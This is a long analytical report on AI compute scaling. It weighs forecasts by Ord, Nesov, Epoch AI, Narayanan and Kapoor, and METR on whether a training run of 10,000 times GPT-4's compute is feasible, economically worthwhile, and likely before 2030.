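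DeepMind's Chinchilla formula has a larger exponent than OpenAI's, but it predicts a much smaller percentage fall in loss. It gives a loss of about 1.83 with GPT-4's compute and 1.72 with 10,000 times more, a fall of only 6%. Ord says the Chinchilla results make the returns look even worse. But this is because the models are getting close to the lowest loss the formula allows, and the 6% fall would be three-quarters of all the improvement still possible.

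### What a small fall in error is worth

The loss is an average over every token, based on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A fall from 1.83 to 1.72 means that the typical probability rises from about 16% to about 18%, and nobody would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for that alone.

The usual reply is that small changes in loss have gone with large changes in what models can do. By the same formula, the step from GPT-2's compute to GPT-4's reduced total loss by only about a fifth, yet GPT-4 was far more capable. One plausible reason is that most tokens are either easy for any decent model, like the end of a stock phrase, or impossible for every model to guess, like a stranger's surname. Much of the remaining improvement may be in the few tokens that depend on following an argument or getting a calculation right, which matter most to an employer.

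Ord accepts much of this. *The Scaling Paradox* acknowledges that financial returns could grow much faster than accuracy, perhaps even faster than spending. That would help explain why a few companies are each investing as much as they can.

Ord has since separated three claims that people often run together:

- The scaling law still holds. Ord thinks it may well.
- Developers are still increasing compute as fast as before. Ord thinks growth in pretraining compute has dropped from more than 10× a year to less than 3×. (Epoch's estimate of about 5× covers a longer period and isn't limited to pretraining.)
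- Each tenfold increase is worth as much as the last. Ord thinks it is worth less, possibly because developers have already used all the books and are now adding things like Reddit comments.

Overall, Ord estimates that pretraining now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4, and is unsure whether the decline is temporary. The third claim matters most for a 10,000× run and is the hardest to test. Ord's main example is GPT-4.5, a model trained with about ten times GPT-4's compute, which OpenAI soon withdrew. But its benchmark scores rose about as much as Epoch expected, and a model can be too expensive to serve even if its abilities don't disappoint.

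Developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, but Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argues that this also scales poorly. Most of the gain comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which the developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning also gives the model much less to learn from. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens on a long problem and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord writes that this reduces the information per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

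Ord also suspects that the cost of running AI agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. One participant in the thread explained why this would make agents worse value for money on longer tasks. If human labour has a fixed hourly wage, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much, but the agent would need more than twice the compute to do it. The same participant thought this too simple, and it probably is, because an agent that can finish a whole project also saves its employer from having to divide up the work and check each piece.

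I think Ord's arithmetic is right, but that its implications for the economy are still unclear. Ord didn't expect progress to slow appreciably until 2027, so rapid progress in 2026 isn't much evidence against the forecast.

### Running short of text

Money can buy more chips, but there is only so much human writing. Epoch counted data among the limits on the size of a run. It could also limit what the finished model is able to do, because DeepMind's formula has separate terms for model size and data:

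L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N and D again stand for parameters and tokens. If D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking, however large the model becomes. With unlimited text, a 2e29 FLOP run would cut GPT-4's removable error about fourfold. With 500 trillion tokens, Epoch's estimate for the indexed web, each used once, the cut would be about 3.5-fold. With 100 trillion tokens, it would be 2.6-fold, and the model would need over 300 trillion parameters to use up the compute. By this formula, then, a shortage of text would remove some of the gain but leave most of it.

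Results may be worse than the formula predicts, because it treats all tokens as equally useful. If developers have already used the best text, models will learn less from the next 100 trillion tokens than from the last 100 trillion. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token also seem to work best with 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 in the Chinchilla rule. At those ratios, a 2e29 run would need about 2,000 to 2,800 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion.

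Developers can train on the same text several times. Small experiments from May 2026 suggest that when developers have only 1/25 of the ideal amount of distinct text, the best approach is to make the model five times larger and train on the text five times. About 110 trillion distinct tokens could then be enough for a 2e29 FLOP run. Training would use the same amount of compute, but inference would cost roughly five times as much per token because the model is larger. The experiments used around 1e19 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude less than this run, and nobody knows whether their results hold at that scale.

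Within limits, synthetic data can add information that repeating existing text can't. For example, a model can attempt a million mathematics problems and a program can discard the wrong answers, leaving solutions that no person has written. Having a model rewrite a textbook in ten ways is closer to repetition. Generated text also can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has done, or how a particular hospital decides which patients to send home.

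People know a lot about their jobs that nobody has written down, as in the hospital example. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) suggests paying people to let developers record them at work and adding the recordings to the next training run. This could work for many desk jobs, but the model's quality would then depend on collecting the recordings as well as on buying compute.

Ord sees hope in the fact that people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, which means a much more efficient way of learning must exist. If researchers found one, they could run it on the enormous data centres the industry has already built.

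### From a better model to a changed economy

The argument about use assumes instead that the models will be very good. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy as other general-purpose technologies have, over decades.

They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals then adopt the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a larger training run directly speeds up only the first.

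Factory electrification, one of Narayanan's examples in a World Bank presentation, shows how long the last stage can take. At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines.

Narayanan gave more detailed reasons in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* One is that reliability has improved much more slowly than ability. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading developers had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Two agents can both score 70% on an ordinary benchmark but differ greatly in usefulness. If one always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can hand those tasks over.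 If the other fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, it is nearly useless for unsupervised work.

Ord's work on agents helps to show how much this matters. Ord found that their failures on longer tasks fit a simple rule, a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is ten hours, the agent is 90% reliable only on tasks of up to an hour and a half, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes. An employer who can't tolerate mistakes will therefore get far less from the agent than its headline figure suggests. On the other hand, if h became 100 times longer, so would the tasks an employer could safely delegate. Under this rule, reliability depends on capability, which weakens the claim that better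 models won't remove the barrier.

Narayanan's main example of a barrier outside the model is software engineering. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and deliver it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. Writing and debugging made up only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and the rest stayed the same, engineers would finish projects 1.5 times as fast. A model 10,000 times larger couldn't improve on this unless it also took over some of the deciding and delivering. Narayanan thinks AI isn't shrinking those parts, and that they may even be growing.

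A new drug has to go through years of clinical trials however quickly AI finds it. Narayanan's other barriers include the work of fitting AI into existing computer systems, giving it the unwritten knowledge of each profession, and changing regulations that forbid its use. People would gradually do this work even if models stopped improving, so he concludes that no capability milestone will suddenly release AI's economic value. If he is right, a developer might earn more over the next few years from better products than from a 10,000× run.

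### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI can change the economy slowly even though hundreds of millions of people took it up within a few years. A company can give everyone access to a new model overnight, but in their view the economy changes only when people use it for something that matters. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on a given day. They also dismiss the well-known chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, because two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

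This is a good reply to counts of users but a weaker one to revenue, because customers don't usually keep paying large and growing bills for something they are only trying out. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost any other industry's. Critics also object to the choice of measures, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) does. But the newsletter How to Think About Technology argued in November 2026 that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". The two sides disagree partly about what to count, since spending can grow very fast from a small base while most companies still work much as they did before.

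### Could AI help install itself?

A sufficiently capable model could do some of the work of reorganising a company to use it, which electric motors couldn't do for factories. It could connect itself to the company's old software, read the manuals and past correspondence, and train the staff. theahura sees no reason why AI couldn't also manage other AIs. The "drop-in remote worker" that Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined would need even less reorganisation, since companies already know how to take on a new employee.

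I think better models would lower several of Narayanan's barriers. Connecting computer systems is mostly software work, and models could learn much of the unwritten knowledge from recordings or time on the job. Reliability should improve too, though it has improved slowly so far and may continue to. Better models would help less with regulation, legal liability and clinical trials, because someone other than the AI company or its customer has to agree to the change. New firms could avoid some of the delay by organising around AI from the start, as new factories did with electricity, but they would still need licences, customers and time to grow.

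Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Even then, they expect outside bottlenecks to remain, and Narayanan doubts that self-improvement in the lab would quickly produce humanlike creativity. He reasons that AI is much better at tasks whose results can be checked, and that nobody has a clear test for creativity.

In November 2026, the group returned to this distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, on which AI is improving rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The group plans to repeat the test as models improve.

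The same November article announced a research organisation, STABL, to study the bottlenecks and how to remove them. Its founders still expect the pace of economic change to depend more on people and organisations changing than on AI capabilities, but they think that pace could change. In medicine, for example, they ask whether computer simulation and reformed regulation could speed up drug testing. If governments and companies removed such obstacles, economic change could take fewer decades, and a much stronger model would be worth more to whoever paid to train it.

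## The view that money will slow scaling before 2030

People who hold the third view accept that larger training runs make better models, but doubt that anyone can keep increasing spending on them at the present rate. Chips do more work per dollar every year, but most of the growth in training compute has come from developers more than doubling their spending each year. If that stops, the 10,000× run could come anywhere from a year or two to more than a decade late, depending on when it stops and how suddenly.

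### The rising price of a training system

Vladimir Nesov made the argument in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) by comparing the hardware used to train successive generations of models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The largest models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, in systems that cost $4 billion to $5 billion, including buildings and power. His example for 2026 was the Abilene site in Texas, where OpenAI was due to get 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion.

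Computing speed rose about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55× a year. Nesov splits the growth into two parts:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, spending grew about 2.35× a year and compute per dollar about 1.4×. If spending kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called $140 billion borderline plausible, but thought $770 billion probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. He made a rougher version of the argument in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, where he put the two costs at $150 billion and $900 billion and concluded that companies would have to pool their resources or stop scaling pretraining before 2030.

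Once spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4× a year. From 2022 to 2028, training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster. At 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050, and developers would have little new human text to train on. So if the models of 2028 or 2029 fell short of some crucial ability, developers might wait decades for it. Nesov did not particularly expect this, but couldn't confidently rule it out.

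The same arithmetic gives a date for the 10,000× run. Starting from Nesov's guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest run of 2026, compute has to grow about 154-fold to reach 2e29. If it grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

ln(154) / ln(g)

| Growth in training compute | Growth in spending this needs | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 2.9× a year | 3.6 years | Around the end of 2029 |
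| 2.5× a year | 1.8× a year | 5.5 years | Late 2031 |
| 1.4× a year | None | 15 years | 2041 |

The 15-year wait assumes that spending stops growing now, which is much more pessimistic than Nesov's 2025 argument. He assumed spending would level off after developers built the $140 billion systems of 2028, each able to train a model with about 5e28 FLOP. That is a quarter of the compute for a 10,000× run. At 1.4× a year, the remaining factor of four would take about four years, which puts the run around 2032.

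### Nesov's projection to 2031

In 2026 Nesov made a more detailed projection based on the power and chips that a leading developer might have. The cost column below was added for this report and uses Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

| Model of | Power for pretraining | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Rough cost of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
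| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | 65 | $13 billion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 | 300 | $44 billion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | 1,000 | $130 billion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 | 4,000 | $220 billion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 | 5,000 | $310 billion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 11,000 | $480 billion |

Compute grows almost fourfold a year until 2028 and about 2.2× a year after that. Spending rises tenfold in the first two years and then only about 1.5× a year. The rest of the later growth comes from better chips, which improve at close to the usual 1.4× a year. Growth is uneven because developers switch from one chip generation to the next all at once. The 2029 and 2030 models both train on Nvidia's Rubin generation, so the 2030 model gains compute only by using more chips.

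Nesov assumes that every run lasts three months, uses 8-bit numbers and keeps the chips busy 40% of the time. He also assumes that a leading company has 10 GW of computing equipment at the end of 2027, 17 GW a year later, 28 GW at the end of 2029 and 40 GW at the end of 2030. From 2027 on, about a quarter to a third of this equipment goes to pretraining the largest model. He bases the later totals on an estimate of worldwide AI compute by the research firm SemiAnalysis. For the 2031 run, he also had to guess the speed and power draw of Feynman, a generation of chips that Nvidia had not yet released.

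Epoch AI's feasibility estimate allowed for a training run of about seven months. A run of that length on Nesov's 2030 hardware would use about 2.3e29 FLOP, so a developer willing to wait could complete a 10,000× run a year earlier than the table suggests.

This projection also involves much more spending than the 2025 argument. At $44 billion per GW, 40 GW of equipment would cost nearly $1.8 trillion. In 2025 Nesov doubted that anyone would build a $770 billion training system by 2030 without an enormous commercial success. A year later he projected that one company would use equipment worth more than twice that amount, though most of it would serve customers or run experiments. He seems to have assumed much of the commercial success that he had considered uncertain in 2025.

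Nesov also guessed how much better each model would be. The 2028 model would have 15 times the compute of the 2026 one. It would also use a smaller fraction of its parameters on each token, which saves compute, but a shortage of text would cancel some of that gain. He puts the combined effect as equivalent to about 20 times the compute. He thinks the 2028 model might be as far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from 2026, as Mythos 5 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

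Nesov expects a smaller gain from 2028 to 2031, about two-thirds of the previous step on a logarithmic scale. Compute would grow 11-fold, the saving from using fewer parameters would not repeat, and the run would need 15 times more text than he thinks developers have. He compares the gain to the gap between Mythos 5 and the average of Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. That gap opened in less than a year, while again of this size would take three. The comparison covers only what pretraining contributes, and Nesov warns that a new method could overturn it at any time.

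### A growing share of the world's chips

A developer can also get more compute by taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You argues that leading developers have been doing this but can't continue for long.

OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips were also improving, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. By You's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to uses such as choosing which posts people see on Instagram, generating images and running smaller companies' models.

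AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had divided the growth in the same way a year earlier. It projects that the world's stock of compute will grow 2.25× a year and a leading company's share of it 1.5×, which together give about 3.4×. If the share stopped growing, the company's compute would grow only 2.25× a year. At that rate, a developer starting from 1.3e27 FLOP would need about six years to reach 2e29.

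You gives a deliberately simple illustration. Suppose the top two developers have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's stock triples. They are growing 33% faster than the world, so after t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

This comes to 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share doubles in about two and a half years. It can then double only a little more than once before reaching 100%, which the formula exceeds in the sixth year.

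From then on, the leaders can grow only as fast as the whole industry. You calculates that to keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even as chips improve. If chips give 1.4× more compute per dollar each year, fourfold growth needs spending to rise almost threefold annually. He starts from capital expenditure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, close to 1% of world output. Doubling that every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. He thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

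The illustration doesn't rule out a 10,000× run on the present trend, because after four years the two leaders would still have more than a third of the world's compute left to take. But if the top five developers start with 45% of the world's compute between them and all grow at the leaders' pace, they would use up the rest in less than three years. Much of the world's capacity is also under long contracts, so a developer may have to pay a high price to get it sooner. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

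### Longer waits between investments

Investors who are willing to pay may still scale up slowly because each larger project takes longer to show results. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that nobody will pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, since overestimating the returns would be ruinous. Investors are more likely to pay for perhaps ten times as much, wait for the products, and then decide whether to pay for more. How fast compute grows then depends on how long they have to wait.

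| One developer's investment in compute | What holds it up | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
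| About $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. When Edelman and Ho wrote, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for the longer waits, they put the date at about 2035, but they concede the effect could be half as large.

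The delay would affect the largest training runs later than the total stock of chips, because for a year or two a developer can devote a larger share of its chips to training. It can also train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4× a year and that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, a limit it expects developers to reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, 5× annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6×.

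Edelman and Ho's argument depends on investors waiting for finished products before committing more money. Investors might not wait if benchmarks became better at predicting what a model would earn. Builders can also work faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money.

Meta's Hyperion campus may already show that companies can shorten the wait for a large site considerably. Edelman and Ho expected it in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now forecasts that it will lead the world by the start of 2028. Chip factories are harder to speed up, because the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

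### How much progress would slow

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to estimate how far slower growth in compute would delay better AI. Like Sevilla and Edelman, they assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Since compute and METR's time horizons had both grown at steady rates, they infer that

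future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon / past growth in compute)

Here growth means growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon.

OpenAI's press-reported spending projections implied that its compute would keep growing at about its historical rate until roughly 2028, then grow more slowly. If compute followed those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for the more reliable AI because more of its progress has to come after the slowdown.

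Whitfill and colleagues tested the idea on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but share methods. A single relationship between compute and time horizon fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

The paper's projected dates are already too late, because they start from time horizons that doubled every seven months, and the doubling has since become much faster. There is no sign that compute growth sped up to match, which is a problem for the method because its formula assumes a fixed ratio between the two growth rates. One possible reason for the mismatch is that AI has begun to speed up research, which the model deliberately leaves out.

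A sharp slowdown in compute growth may not slow AI progress right away. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that developers take a while to learn how to use much larger clusters and can get more out of their existing chips once they stop expanding so fast. This reader expected a sharp slowdown by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

### Cheaper chips and growing revenue

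Nesov's estimate of 1.4× a year may be too low for the first years after spending levels off, because chip prices include a large profit for Nvidia that would probably shrink if demand weakened. The same reader expected this to make data centres with Nvidia chips 30% to 60% cheaper.

Nesov answered with a rough calculation that put the cost of an H100 campus at about $49,000 per chip, including about $34,000 for servers. Even if 90% of the server price were profit, eliminating that profit would cut the total by only about 62%. That would take 2.8 years off the 22 he had estimated for the next 2,000-fold increase. By the same reasoning, the 15-year wait for a 10,000× run would fall to about 12 years.

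Lower prices would help only once, and they would come when AI was selling badly and developers had the least money to spend. In 2026, however, Epoch AI reported that an hour on an AI chip had become about 30% more expensive that year, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A long slump might also slow improvements in chips, because chip designers pay for research out of sales.

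Another reader estimated growth from chip production instead of spending. If factories produce 1.3× more chip area each year and each unit of area does 1.2× more work, compute grows about 1.56× a year. Nesov later allowed for some growth in investment and moved the date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045, which implies nearly the same rate. But he expected a painful contraction in the early 2030s followed by recovery, so compute could average that rate and still hardly grow for several years.

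You also points out that the world's stock of chips keeps growing when annual spending is flat, because new chips add to the old ones. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year and spending then freezes, while chips keep improving by 1.4× a year. If nobody retires the old chips, the stock grows about 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third. A developer that could train on old and new chips together would slow down much less abruptly than one that had to buy a new cluster for each model.

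The most important objection to this view is that revenue may grow fast enough to pay for continued scaling. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project put the leading developers' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1× annually. Extending this to the end of 2031 gives $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world, and the group admits that the extrapolation is somewhat silly. But only two more years of growth at that rate would bring revenue to about $340 billion, more than twice the $140 billion price of Nesov's training system. Even so, the group thinks there is a significant chance that growth in compute and other inputs will slow soon, as developers reach limits on chips, investment and energy.

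If revenue disappoints, companies may cut their spending sharply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that growth in training compute would then slow substantially and that further gains would depend more on better algorithms.

A company that can afford a larger run won't necessarily profit from it. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company that chooses how large a model to train and how much to charge for it. Each customer starts paying once the model is good enough for their work. Under the default assumptions about demand, the most profitable training budget grows by at most 4.1× a year. If demand rises in proportion to quality, the limit is about 7.6×. Epoch estimates that training compute grows 5× a year, which Hao and Merrill conclude is too fast to maximize profit under the default assumptions.

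That comparison seems to mix units, because the 4.1× limit applies to dollars and Epoch's 5× applies to operations. Hao and Merrill assume that hardware delivers 1.37× as many operations per dollar each year, so 5× in operations is only about 3.6× in dollars, which is within the limit.

Two of their warnings don't depend on this comparison. If chips stopped improving, the default limit would fall to 3× a year and the most generous one to about 4.7×, both below the current 5×. If developers ran out of useful data, cheaper chips would no longer justify training a larger model. Hao and Merrill leave out competition and the possibility that better models speed up AI research, either of which could lead a company to spend more than it should according to their model.

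## How much capability past increases in compute have bought

The results of past large increases in compute are the best available guide to what a 10,000× run might do. Training compute grew by a factor of perhaps 650,000 between GPT-2 in 2019 and the largest runs of 2026. But developers also changed their methods over those years and mostly kept secret how much compute they used, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' improvement came from compute.

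### Measuring models on one scale

GPT-2 would score close to zero on the tests that challenge today's models, and today's models have solved most of the tests from 2019. The evaluator METR gets round this by giving models software tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to days. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

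p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), or grows about tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Greenblatt estimated that doubling took around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

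The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An estimated horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

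Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

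The table lists METR's horizons alongside outside estimates of training compute. The horizons for the two 2025 models are METR's figures as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2e21 | 1/10,000 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 25 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
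| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably under 2e26 | Probably under 10 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Perhaps 1.3e27 | Perhaps 65 | Up to 27 hours |

### GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-2's size but not GPT-4's, so the estimate for GPT-4 is based on its hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips could perform about 6.4e25 operations in 95 days, so the estimate of 2.1e25 implies that they ran at a third of their capacity, which is ordinary for a large run.

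The horizon rose about 150-fold between the two models. If compute had caused the whole rise, each tenfold increase in compute would have multiplied the horizon by about 3.5. Better algorithms caused some of the rise, so the effect of compute was smaller.

Since GPT-4, the horizon has risen about 400-fold, while the largest runs have grown perhaps 65-fold. The horizon has therefore grown 27-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Some of this progress was the easy kind that Fithian describes, but the rise from 30 minutes to 27 hours was not, and it alone amounts to a ninefold gain for each tenfold increase in compute. Either compute became far more productive after 2023, or something else began to drive much of the progress.

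### GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a large increase in pretraining, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

It is uncertain how much more compute GPT-4.5 used than GPT-4. A common estimate is ten times as much, but Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, which is only three times as much. The difference matters because test scores that are normal for a tenfold increase would be impressive for a threefold one. Epoch's figure can't settle the question, because Epoch appears to have inferred it from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. Such estimates can be off by as much as a factor of five, and using them to work out how much compute improves the scores would be circular.

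Grok 4 and GPT-5 make a cleaner comparison because they came out a month apart. Grok 4 used between 2.5 and 8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5's horizon was about a quarter longer than Grok 4's. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

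OpenAI got more capability from less compute by focusing on reinforcement learning for a smaller model. Until then, most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning training let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch based its estimate on limited data.

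This was cheap only because the later training started so small. When it takes 1% of the compute, tripling it adds just 2% to the bill. Epoch cites one estimate that reasoning training is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would catch up with pretraining in eight months, and tripling it from then on would roughly double the cost of the whole run.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

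The best evidence that larger models still bring large gains comes from 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the gain at more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months.

Anthropic has confirmed little of the common view that the leap came from a bigger model. Its account of the training describes the kinds of data used but gives no parameter count or amount of compute. Greenblatt guessed about 1e27 FLOP, or 50 times GPT-4's compute, starting from Anthropic's overall supply of chips. There is also some indirect evidence that Mythos Preview is bigger. Leaked information placed it in a new tier of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic charged its partners five times Opus 4.6's price per token.

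A run of 1e27 FLOP would have been roughly on the industry's long-term trend. If the guess is right, Anthropic was mostly catching up with that trend after a period in which leading developers had favoured smaller models. That would also help explain why the leap looks smaller when Mythos Preview is compared with other companies' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

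A reader commenting on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the trend from before Mythos. Opus 4.7 presumably shared many of Mythos's methods but not its size, so this supports the view that size produced the leap. But the same reader noted that if Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's output, the larger model may have kept the smaller one on trend.

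Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from autumn 2026, is one of the few models whose developer has said why it did better than expected. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) credits the above-trend score to more compute and more organisational investment. Argon scored 53 on the independent index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), compared with 30 for Google's previous model above its small "Flash" class. But Google had since released a Flash model that was better than that previous model, and Argon beat it by only 12 points.

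The compute used to run a model also affects these scores. Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index, but it generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. Comparing only their training runs would leave out this difference in inference.

### Dividing the progress among its causes

No study has separated all the causes, but there are usable estimates for several of them.

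| Cause | Estimate | Basis | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 5× a year (90% range 4× to 6×) | Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models | The largest models are often not the best |
| Algorithmic progress | About 3.5× a year | Growth in horizons that compute doesn't explain, from Whitfill and colleagues | Relies on two model families |
| Reasoning training | Worth about 10× pretraining compute, once | Epoch AI's benchmark comparisons | Varies by benchmark |
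| AI speeding up research | 1.7× faster progress at Anthropic | Lifland and colleagues, from a METR estimate | One company, wide range |

Combining the first two rows gives growth in effective compute of about 17.5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 56% of that growth. That share varies only from 53% to 59% across Epoch's range for compute growth, but the estimate for algorithms is much less certain. Compute's share would be 70% if algorithms improved 2× a year and 41% if they improved 10× a year.

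These shares describe the largest runs, but Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so compute grew by less than 1.6× a year. At that rate, compute would account for only about a quarter of the growth in effective compute. This is probably the better description of 2023 to 2025, and it explains how horizons could rise so fast while training compute grew so slowly.

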